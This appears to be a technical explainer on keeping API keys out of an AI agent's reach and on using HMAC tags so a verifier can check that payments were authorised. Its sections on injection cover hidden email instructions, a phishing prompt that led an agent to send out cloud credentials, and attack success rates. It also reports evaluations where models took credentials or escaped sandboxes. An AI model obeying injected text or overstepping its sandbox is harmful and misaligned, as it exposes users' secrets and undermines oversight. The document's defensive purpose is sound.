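# Keeping a secret outside an agent's context window: credential isolation and HMAC-based verification tokens

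## Why a model that reads untrusted text cannot keep a secret

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call tools and act in a loop. Most useful tools require a credential, a secret that gives access to a service, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Credential isolation means keeping those secrets where neither the model nor the code it runs can read them. Verification tokens let the program that executes an action first check that a trusted component authorised it. The trusted component records the authorised action and attaches a short tag, which it computes from the record and a secret key using HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). Engineers want both protections because agents read text written by strangers, which can change what a model does.

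Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent that reads her email, deletes files on the shared drive and sends payments through the bank's API. She asks it to pay this week's invoices and delete the duplicates.

The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles the input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the bookkeeper's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model's context window is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. That output may be a sentence for the bookkeeper or a tool call, which is a few structured lines that name a tool and its arguments, here a payee, an account and an amount. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Many agents also write and execute code, usually in a sandbox, an environment with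 restricted access to files and the network.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes tools that retrieve information from tools that change something. The bookkeeper's agent has both, so an email that arrives in the inbox can lead to a payment. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that steers the model towards an attacker's goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, gives a similar example. An attacker sends an email with a hidden line asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had wanted that, if the attack succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

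### An instruction is not access control

The bank's API requires a key with every request. The quickest way to make the agent work is to put the key in the system prompt, followed by the instruction "Never reveal this key."

Ordinary access control is a check that runs outside the party making the request. A file server, for example, compares a user's identity with a list of permissions, and nothing the user types alters that comparison. If the user is not on the list, the server does not send the file.

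No such check enforces the line "Never reveal this key" in the system prompt. The harness joins the system prompt *s*, the request *u* and the email *e*, and software splits the result into a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered word fragments. The model computes the probability of each possible output *y* from that sequence, *p*(*y* | *s*, *u*, *e*), and the harness samples from the distribution. Markers in the sequence show where the email starts, and the model is trained to give less weight to instructions found there, but the markers are also tokens and the lower weight is a learned tendency. The line in the system prompt makes outputs that contain the key less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the attacker can influence their probability by choosing *e*.

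A filter that searches the output for the key would miss an encoded copy. The attacker may not even need to see the key, since a tool call that uses it to pay the wrong account would be just as harmful.

Instructions do have some effect. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that placed useful resources outside an agent's permitted area and recorded whether Claude models took them to finish routine tasks. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), stating the rules of the environment reduced attempts to break them. Claude Mythos 5 misused the resources in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did so in 0.6 to 1.6%. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and removed its product safeguards, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Exame also reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents advises that model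 behaviour is not a security control.

A credential within a model's reach is at some risk even when nobody attacks. A similar test from earlier that month included credentials in the bait and covered more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

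### How a pasted key spreads

Now suppose the developer left the key out, and the bookkeeper, tired of error messages, pastes it into the chat herself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a chain of five stages.

| Stage | What happens | The bookkeeper's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | A message, prompt template, source file or tool configuration contains a reusable secret | She pastes the bank key into the chat |
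| 2. Propagation | Context, history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate the secret | Half a dozen copies exist by the evening |
| 3. Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error prompts disclosure or misuse | An invoice email carries a hidden request |
| 4. Execution | A token with broad privileges authorises reads, writes, deletions or spending | The bank accepts a payment to the attacker |
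| 5. Persistence | A long-lived bearer token works outside the original agent, user and session | The attacker uses the key from another machine the following week |

A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who has it, without further proof of identity. Most API keys work this way, so a leaked copy works as well as the original.

The key gets copied even without an attacker. The harness saves the conversation, including the key, and sends it again with the next model call. A log of model requests keeps another copy for debugging. If the agent has long-term memory, it may save the key under payment settings in its notes on the session, and a search of those notes can bring it back weeks later in an unrelated task. The agent writes a short script to batch the payments and puts the key in it. The script fails, the server's error message includes the faulty request, and the key enters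 the context again. When the bookkeeper notices and deletes her chat message, she removes only one copy. Kenney and colleagues point out that engineers designed these systems to retain and retrieve information, so nobody can easily say afterwards how far the secret went.

Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-scanning software, of about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024. This figure deserves some caution because it depends on the company's own detectors and doesn't measure how many keys still worked. They also cite an academic study by Meli and colleagues, which found that many secrets in public repositories stayed valid long after the commit. Agents that read code and documents will come across such keys whether or not a user pastes one.

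### When the instruction comes from the user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which the hostile text arrived through an employee instead of an email. A researcher sent a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps asked Claude to read the file with the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of them.

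The 25 runs show that the model had no reliable way to notice the phishing, though they all used one prompt and so don't give a rate for phishing in general. Defences trained into the model and the classifiers around it check actions against the user's intent, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, through limits on outgoing network traffic and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

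Nobody had pasted the credentials into a prompt. They were in a file, and the agent brought them into its context window with one tool call. Keeping a secret out of the prompt therefore achieves little if the agent can fetch it, so the secret also has to be out of the sandbox's reach.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The team added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

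Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a developer guide to a model released in September 2026, warns that the model may still follow instructions inside text a user pasted. It suggests marking such text in the user's message, which again makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

### How often injection succeeds now

The best models have become hard to steer with hostile text from outside. Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The attack success rate was roughly 0.1% for single attempts and around 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the attack after each failure.

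Newer figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that the firm picked from public competitions because they worked on many models. The September system card gives these probabilities that an attacker finds at least one working attack:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
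| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and in between 24% and 53% against most others. The rate also depends on the setting. For Fable 5.1, it was 4.1% after 15 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools. The bookkeeper's agent works through tool calls, so it would fall into the group with the lowest rate.

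That 0.0% should give her some comfort, but it describes one fixed set of attacks. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. By then, the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test conditions had changed so that Anthropic's safety classifiers could hand some requests to an older model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attack patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones.

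A result of zero needs the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

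Repeated attempts help the attacker, but how much they help varies. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no success in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Buyers can rarely compare companies this way. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for one setting and that Google published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models.

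Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

If an attack works once in a thousand tries, an attacker who sends it to a thousand inboxes can expect one success and loses almost nothing from the 999 failures. A rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most software faults, but a single disclosure of a bank key is enough, because whoever has the key can use it until someone revokes it.

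### The attacker and the two problems

Designs that keep keys away from the model assume a stronger attacker than these rates would justify. The attacker can write content that the agent reads, whether an email, a web page, a file or a passage that a user pastes in good faith. The attacker can also steer the model's output, so any tool call, with any arguments, may be the attacker's choice, as may any code that the agent runs in its sandbox. The designs assume that the attacker does not have the key or control the process that holds it. They do not require anyone to estimate how often an attacker succeeds in steering the model, because they assume that it can always happen.

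This covers what Kim and colleagues call external adversaries, who plant content for the agent to find, and user-level adversaries, who control part of its input. It leaves out most of what they class as internal, such as a backdoor in the model's weights that comes with control of the host machine. Memory is hard to classify, because an attacker who can only write emails may still get text into the agent's own notes. Anthropic notes that an injection in an agent's persistent memory loads again at every start.

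Defending against this attacker has two separate goals. One is to keep the key secret, which depends largely on where it is stored. Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping all reusable credentials out of the context and the sandbox eliminates introduction and propagation by design, because most of the places that would have stored a copy never receive one. The bookkeeper's firm could give the bank key to a credential broker, a separate process that adds the key to requests on the agent's behalf.

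Moving the key out of the context window does not prove that somebody authorised the request. An injected email can still make the agent emit a well-formed payment to the attacker's account, and the broker will attach the key, because that is what it is built to do. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a component that someone without authority tricks into using its own. Kenney and colleagues scored such threats before and after moving credentials into a vault, on their own scale, which runs to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for a connection with excessive privileges only from 20 to 15. The scores are expert judgments, not measurements, but the ordering is what one would expect, because where a token is stored does not change which payments it permits.

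The bank's records wouldn't help much afterwards either. If an injection has steered the agent, the payment appears in the log as a successful, authorised API call, as Anthropic observes of data theft. To refuse the payment in time, the program that executes it needs evidence in the request that someone other than the model approved this payee and this amount. The model must be unable to produce that evidence, whatever it has read.

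## What an HMAC tag proves

An HMAC tag can serve as that evidence. Suppose the bookkeeper approves each payment on a page that the model cannot reach. A trusted program, the issuer, then records the payment and tags the record using a secret signing key. A second program, the verifier, holds the same key and sits between the agent and the bank. It recomputes the tag from the record it receives and lets the payment through only if the two tags match. An attacker who steers the model can write any record, but cannot feasibly compute its tag without the key.

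### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns any number of bytes into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 32 bytes (256 bits). If one character of the input changes, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Finding a collision, two different inputs with the same hash, should also be infeasible.

A hash alone would reveal accidental damage to a payment record, but it wouldn't stop an attacker. Computing a hash requires no key, so the attacker could change the payee and attach the hash of the new record.

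Some ways to add a key are better than others because of how most hash functions work. SHA-256 pads the input, appends its original length and splits the result into 64-byte blocks *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. It starts from a fixed public value *h*₀, and a compression function *f* mixes in one block at a time: *h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ). The last value, *h*ₙ, is the hash. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 work the same way but output only 128 and 160 bits.

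### Why the key cannot simply go in front

The obvious tag, *H*(*K* ‖ *m*), is vulnerable to a length extension attack. Here *H* is the hash function, *K* is the key, *m* is the message and ‖ joins two strings. *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication* (Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk, 1996), the paper that introduced HMAC, describes the attack. The tag is the value *h*ₙ that the hash function reached after the last block. Since the compression function *f* is public, anyone who sees the tag can continue from there with more blocks. This produces a valid tag for a longer message, made up of the original, its padding and whatever the attacker added. The attacker needs to know the key's length, which is easy to guess, but not the key itself.

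If the genuine record names a stationery supplier's account, the attacker could append a second account field naming their own account. A payment program that uses the last account field would then pay the attacker, and the tag would still be correct.

Putting the key at the end, *H*(*m* ‖ *K*), prevents length extension, but two messages that collide under the plain hash will have the same tag whatever the key is. An attacker could search on their own computers for a harmless message and a harmful one that collide, get the harmless one approved and reuse its tag for the other.

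Some newer hash functions don't have the extension problem. SHA-3 reveals only part of its internal state, so the output alone isn't enough to continue the hash. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) list KMAC, which builds on the function underlying SHA-3, as an approved alternative to HMAC in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. HMAC is the usual way to avoid the problem with SHA-256.

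### Computing and checking a tag

HMAC applies the hash function twice:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K′* ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*((*K′* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, the specification that engineers know as RFC 2104, define the parts as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *H* | The hash function, for example SHA-256 |
| *K* | The secret key |
| *K′* | The key with zero bytes added until it fills one block (64 bytes for SHA-256); a key longer than a block goes through *H* first |
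| *m* | The message, here the payment record |
| ipad | The inner pad, the byte 0x36 repeated to fill one block |
| opad | The outer pad, the byte 0x5C repeated to fill one block |
| ⊕ | Exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ |
| ‖ | Joining two strings end to end |

With SHA-256 and a 32-byte key, the issuer does this:

1. It adds 32 zero bytes to *K*, which gives the 64 bytes of *K′*.
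2. It XORs *K′* with ipad and puts the payment record after the result.
3. It hashes that string to get a 32-byte inner hash.
4. It XORs *K′* with opad and puts the inner hash after the result.
5. It hashes this second string. The 32 bytes that come out are the tag.

The issuer sends the record and the tag. The verifier repeats the five steps on the record it received and compares the result with the attached tag, using a comparison that doesn't leak timing information. If even one digit of the amount has changed, the tags differ and the verifier rejects the record. An extra space would have the same effect, so both programs must work on identical bytes. HMAC does not encrypt the record, so anyone who sees it can read it.

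Length extension fails here because the attacker would have to continue from the inner hash but can see only the outer hash. Extending the outer hash doesn't help either, because in a genuine tag it covers one block of key material and exactly 32 bytes of inner hash, with no suffix.

Krawczyk and colleagues published test values so that programmers can check their code. With MD5 as the hash function, the key "Jefe" and the message "what do ya want for nothing?" must give the tag 750c783e6ab0b503eaa86e310a5db738. The 1996 paper swaps the two pad bytes, so code written from it would fail this test and produce tags that a standard verifier rejects.

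### What forgery means

Bellare and colleagues define security as a contest. The attacker does not have *K* but may choose messages *m*₁, …, *m*_q one after another and see the correct tag for each. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for any other message. A tag scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing time and a feasible number of tags wins with more than negligible probability.

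The assumption that an attacker can get tags for records of their choice is close to an agent's situation. Someone who sends the bookkeeper invoices chooses the payee and amount in records that she then approves, and a steered agent might pass the tags on. None of those tags should help the attacker with a payment she has not approved.

The 1996 proof starts with a version of HMAC that has two independent random keys, one for the inner hash and one for the outer. Suppose an attacker forges a tag for a new message *x*. The inner hash of *x* may equal the inner hash of an earlier message, in which case the attacker has found a collision in a hash function whose key is secret. Call the highest probability of that ε_F. Otherwise the inner hash is new, and the attacker has predicted what the keyed compression function gives for an input it has never processed. Call the highest probability of that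 ε_f. The probability of a forgery is therefore at most

ε_F + ε_f.

Both terms should be tiny for a good hash function. HMAC uses the pads to derive its two keys from the single key *K*, so its proof also assumes that an attacker cannot tell the derived keys from random ones.

The best general attack in the paper collects tags until two messages collide. For a 128-bit hash function, this takes about 2⁶⁴ messages tagged with the same key, which Krawczyk and colleagues estimate would take 250,000 years of continuous traffic on a one-gigabit link. For SHA-256, the attack needs about 2¹²⁸ messages. The attacker can't speed this up with more computers, because only someone who has the key can compute the tags.

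The assumption about collisions later failed for MD5. Mihir Bellare's 2006 paper, *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, removed it from the security proof. The new proof assumes only that the compression function, with a secret key, gives outputs that nobody without the key can tell from random ones. This explains why MD5 collisions did not lead directly to forged HMAC-MD5 tags, although a new system has no reason to use MD5.

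In *Another look at HMAC*, Koblitz and Menezes (2012) found that the version of HMAC in Bellare's proof treats key length differently from the standardised version, and proved that the difference can matter for security. They also described a practical attack on NIST's version when there are many users. These results are a reason to give every key the same full length and choose each at random, but hardly a reason to avoid HMAC. NIST has since proposed withdrawing its HMAC standard, FIPS 198-1, and replacing it with Sönmez Turan and Brandão's draft, but only because the standard's text is out of date and belongs in another series of publications.

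### The odds of a lucky guess

An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. A tag of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and the attacker can check a guess only by sending it to the verifier.

A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ in a year, so the chance that one of them is right is roughly 1 in 10²². A 32-bit tag has only about 4.3 billion possible values. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker would try them all in 50 days and succeed after 25 days on average. The table gives average times for one fixed message and an attacker who never repeats a guess.

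| Tag length | 1,000 guesses a second | 1 billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 25 days | 2 seconds |
| 64 bits | 290 million years | 290 years |
| 80 bits | 19 trillion years | 19 million years |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10²⁷ years | 5 × 10²¹ years |

An HMAC-SHA256 tag is 256 bits long, but a program may keep only the leftmost bits to save space. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least 80 bits and at least half the hash length, which means at least 128 bits for SHA-256.

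The verifier can also limit the number of guesses. If it blocks a key after 100 failed checks, an attacker has only about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing even a 32-bit tag. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require a limit on failed checks per key. However, an attacker could then stop all payments by sending 100 bad tags, so with a full-length tag, a very low limit may do more harm than good.

### Random keys, secret keys and correct code

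All these odds assume the attacker is guessing the tag, but guessing a weak key is much faster. An attacker who has one genuine record and its tag can try keys on their own computer, where the verifier's limit doesn't apply. A key of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possible values, and a billion tries a second covers them in three and a half minutes. A key of 32 random bytes has as many possible values as a full SHA-256 tag.

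The key also has to stay secret, and so does anything that can replace it. To save time, a program may process the two key blocks once and store the intermediate results. Krawczyk and colleagues stress that these results need the same protection as the key, since anyone who has them can compute tags.

Correct verifier code is the easiest condition to overlook, because a faulty verifier still accepts every genuine tag. If the verifier lets the sender choose the tag's length, an attacker can start with an 8-bit tag and find the right value in at most 256 tries. The attacker then keeps those bits, extends the tag by 8 more, and repeats the search, recovering the whole 128-bit tag in at most 4,096 tries. Sönmez Turan and Brandão's draft therefore requires the length of a truncated tag to stay fixed for as long as the key is in use.

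Mondoo's *CVE 2026 6331*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, describes a bug of this sort found in 2026. The verification function only checked that the tag was not too long, so a shortened or even empty tag could pass. The entry rates the severity at 2.1 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs local access. Still, the strength of SHA-256 gives no protection if the verifier accepts an empty tag. A test suite for a verifier should include a genuine tag, an empty tag, a short tag and a tag for a different record.

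### What a valid tag leaves open

If the key is secret and the code is correct, a matching tag shows that someone with the key computed it over exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove several other things the bookkeeper might want to know about the payment.

An HMAC tag does not prove that a request is new. A copy of last month's record and tag still passes the check today, so the record needs to include something that lets the verifier recognise an old copy.

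She would also like to know that she should make the payment, but a valid tag doesn't show this. If a forged invoice fools her into approving a payment to the attacker, the issuer will compute a valid tag for it. The same can happen without any human mistake. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a study of how agents handle forged instructions, Leong (2026) considers a program that takes in documents and tags whatever it stores. If a document contains an attacker's instruction, the instruction gets a valid tag. The tag shows which system took in the text, but not whether anyone should obey it.

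A valid HMAC tag doesn't show whether the issuer or the verifier made it, because both hold the same key. If an unexplained payment appears in the log with a valid tag, the firm's auditor can't tell from the tag whether the issuer authorised the payment or someone broke into the verifier and forged the record there. Adding a field that names the issuer doesn't help, because anyone with the key can fill in that field and compute a valid tag.

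### Shared keys and public-key signatures

In a public-key signature scheme, only the signer's private key can produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A verifier that holds only the public key cannot forge signatures, so an intruder who copies everything on the verifier still cannot authorise a payment elsewhere.

| | HMAC tag | Public-key signature |
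|---|---|---|
| Who can create it | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the private key |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the public key |
| What an intruder gains from the verifier's key | The ability to forge | Nothing secret |
| Evidence for an outsider | Weak, since the verifier could have made the tag | Strong, if only the signer has the private key |

The last row shows what Sönmez Turan and Brandão mean when they write that the assurance from a shared key does not transfer to third parties. Developers often speak of "signing" with HMAC, which can mislead. Leong uses the word too, but explains in a footnote that the tags can't be verified publicly or used as proof against a signer who later denies having signed.

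HMAC is enough for the bookkeeper's firm as long as the firm runs both the issuer and the verifier and would trust either to authorise payments. The tag is short and takes very little computation, and the firm has only one key to manage.

The firm would need signatures if the bank itself checked the approvals. With a shared key, the bank could create an approval and claim it came from the firm, and the firm could disown a genuine one by blaming the bank. No court or auditor could settle the dispute from the tag. Signatures also make sense when many services check the same approvals. If fifty services share one HMAC key, an attacker who breaks into the weakest one can forge approvals for the other forty-nine. The firm could contain the damage by giving each service its own HMAC key, but the issuer would then have fifty keys to manage.

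A signature leaves the other questions where they were. An old signed record still verifies, and so does a signed payment to a fraudster.

### Why the model should neither compute nor check tags

Ordinary code should handle the tags, even though the model already reads the records. To compute a tag, the model would need the signing key in its context window, where that key would be no safer than the bank key. Using the model also has no benefit, because ordinary code computes a tag in microseconds. Even for a short record, HMAC-SHA256 takes 256 rounds of exact 32-bit arithmetic, and one wrong bit makes the tag invalid.

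A model without the key can't tell a genuine tag from 32 random bytes that an attacker made up. It can only judge whether the record and the text around it look right.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove how little such a judgment can achieve. They consider any system that decides from text alone, with no separate information about who wrote which part. Let *p*_L be the probability that it accepts a value when the record comes from a legitimate source, and *p*_A the probability when the attacker wrote the record. Then

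*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates the genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the two rates are equal. A better model can't get around this, because the bound holds for every possible way of reading the text. In the design that Fei and colleagues propose, ordinary code outside the model therefore computes the tags when messages arrive and checks them later.

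In practice, models also do worse than the bound requires, because their decisions shift with the wording. Leong tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, with forged requests to delete files in a harmless simulation. The model refused in all 119 trials where the request carried conspicuous markers of authority such as "OVERRIDE". It complied in 84% of 150 trials where the same deletion was presented calmly as routine maintenance, with no claim of authority. Leong also ran a program that repeatedly rewrote its attack to get past defences placed in the prompt. Within 50 queries, it found a wording that beat the strongest single defence of the older GPT-4.1-mini every time, but it failed against Claude Sonnet 5 after 900 queries. Nobody has independently replicated these results, and the requests tested had no tags. But a model that checks tags would read the same kinds of text around them,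 including a polite note that another system has already verified the tag.

Giving the model the key to check the tag would risk disclosing the key again, and the model could still read the note. If the model calls a checking program as a tool but then decides for itself whether to pay, an attacker can still steer that decision. The program that sends the payment has to compare the tags itself and refuse to pay if they don't match. The model can carry the record and its tag from the issuer to that program, and if it changes a character on the way, the payment doesn't go through.

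## Where credentials and signing keys are kept

The bookkeeper's firm has two secrets to store, a bank key and a signing key. Her agent uses the bank key for every payment but never needs to see it. The agent doesn't need the signing key, which produces the tags on approved payments. This section compares places to store the two keys by what the agent could read if an attacker controlled everything the model writes.

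| Where the key is | What a fully steered agent can read | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The key | Use of the key from anywhere, until someone revokes it |
| In an environment variable or file that the agent's code can open | The key, after one command | The same |
| In a separate process on the same machine | No key, as long as the operating system keeps the two processes apart | Any request that the other process allows |
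| Outside the sandbox or virtual machine | No key, unless the code breaks out of the sandbox | Any request that the outside program allows |
| In a hardware or cloud key service that signs but never exports | No key, even after a breakout | Signatures or tags, if the agent has permission to ask for them |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so code inside it cannot directly access the real machine's files and processes.

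### Keys that the agent's code can open

Developers put keys in environment variables to keep them out of source code. That works fairly well for an ordinary program, whose code is fixed before it runs. But an agent writes new code during the task, and that code inherits the same variables.

The first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, had this weakness. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how it ran the harness and Claude's generated code in one container, a lightweight isolated environment, with the credentials beside them. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the tokens found there to start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work. Anthropic calls narrower tokens an obvious mitigation, but one that depends on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited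 token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

Keys also end up in places nobody planned. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. A security audit found 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials, in the file that one agent's command shell loads at start-up. Two agents had credentials in configuration files that any process on the machine could read.

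The best count of such leaks covers agent skills, which are installable packages of written instructions and scripts. Many skills run directly on the user's machine and can read its environment variables and credential files. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that were on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the skills' instructions and code, which narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the content the skill processed. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak.

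Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks, with 1,708 separate issues among them. Careless developers had written 437 of these skills and attackers the other 83. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its script sent the user's credential file to an outside address.

Most of the careless leaks came from debugging. A developer prints a token to check that a script works and forgets to delete the line. In an ordinary program the token appears on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness captures printed output and adds it to the context window. The token ends up there without any attack, even if the developer had kept it out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 issues to this pattern, which is 73.5% of the 1,371 careless issues and 59% of all 1,708.

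The study gives less evidence about how easily the leaks happen. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. But in their test results, 237 skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and were included because an injected instruction worked. Only the other 283 leaked in at least two ordinary runs. On the other hand, the researchers probably missed some leaks, because their code analysis didn't follow a key that a script copies from one variable to another.

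Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were keys written directly into the skills' files. Deleting a key from the original repository didn't remove it from other people's copies, and the researchers found deleted keys in more than 50 of those copies. Only revoking the key at the service makes the copies harmless.

### How a brokered request works

A credential broker lets the agent use the bank key without holding it. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes the process for the company's own open-source broker, Agent Vault. With response cleaning added, which some brokers do and others don't, a payment goes like this:

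1. The agent's code writes a request to the bank's API. Where the key belongs, it puts a placeholder such as "bank_key_here".
2. The sandbox's network settings send the request to the broker instead of the bank.
3. The broker identifies the session, either from a session token or from the connection itself.
4. It looks up the destination and checks the request against the policy for that session.
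5. It fetches the real key, decrypts it in memory and swaps it for the placeholder.
6. It sends the request to the bank over its own encrypted connection. To the bank, this looks like any other authenticated request.
7. It removes any credentials from the bank's response and passes the rest to the agent.

The agent's request is encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt it before making the swap. The sandbox has to accept the broker's certificate in place of the bank's for this to work. The broker can therefore read everything the agent sends and receives, which makes it a valuable target.

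With some brokers, the model calls a tool by name or picks an identifier such as "github", and the broker builds the authenticated part of the request without a placeholder. Placeholders, however, let existing programs keep working. The guide *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* sets a dummy token only because GitHub's command-line program checks that one is present. A network rule for GitHub's API then supplies the real authorisation header. OpenAI also documents placeholders for its hosted sandboxes, where a network proxy inserts the secret for approved hosts.

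The policy check can be more specific than a list of hosts. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, the proxy lets the agent read from GitHub's API but blocks requests that write or delete. When Claude Code tries to add a file, the proxy blocks the request and logs the reason. For the bookkeeper, such a rule could let the agent read account balances without approval while payments go through a stricter check.

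In Anthropic's current vaults for Managed Agents, much of the protection depends on the developer's settings. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a developer can list the hosts for which the proxy may replace a placeholder with the secret. If an injection sends the placeholder to any other host, the attacker receives a meaningless string. A second setting limits the replacement to the request's headers. Anthropic describes the body as more exposed, because agents often assemble it from the content they are working on. If the developer omits this setting, the proxy can insert the secret in both the headers and the body.

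These vaults also don't remove secrets from responses. If a program uses the stored secret to fetch a temporary access token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

Some tools don't use a broker. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a GitHub connector that puts the token in an environment variable and configures git to use it. The connector keeps the token out of the saved conversation, but code in the sandbox can read it unless a proxy replaces the value.

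### Closing the other routes

The HTTPS_PROXY environment variable configures the agent's programs to send their requests to Infisical's broker. Most programs use this setting, but nothing forces them to, and a steered agent can write one that ignores it. The firm therefore needs a firewall outside the sandbox that blocks every connection except the one to the broker.

Letting the agent connect directly to the internet would be a risk even though it has only the placeholder, which the bank would refuse. The agent may come across other credentials, such as a forgotten key in a document or one that the attacker put in an email, and a direct connection would let it use them without any policy check or log entry. It could also send the bookkeeper's bank statements, which it had fetched legitimately through the broker, to any address on the internet.

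Many cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where a program can request credentials that belong to the machine itself. If code in the sandbox can reach this service, the agent can obtain a different and perhaps more powerful credential, even if the bank key is kept elsewhere.

Even with all these routes closed, the agent can still use the broker. The bank won't accept the agent's session token, but the broker will, so a steered agent can request every payment the policy allows, as often as the policy allows. If the session token is a bearer token and the broker accepts connections from the internet, the agent can also send the token to the attacker, who can then make those requests from elsewhere. Infisical therefore recommends making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network. Short-lived session tokens and request limits reduce the damage further, but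 someone still has to decide which payments the policy should allow.

### Brokers on the agent's machine

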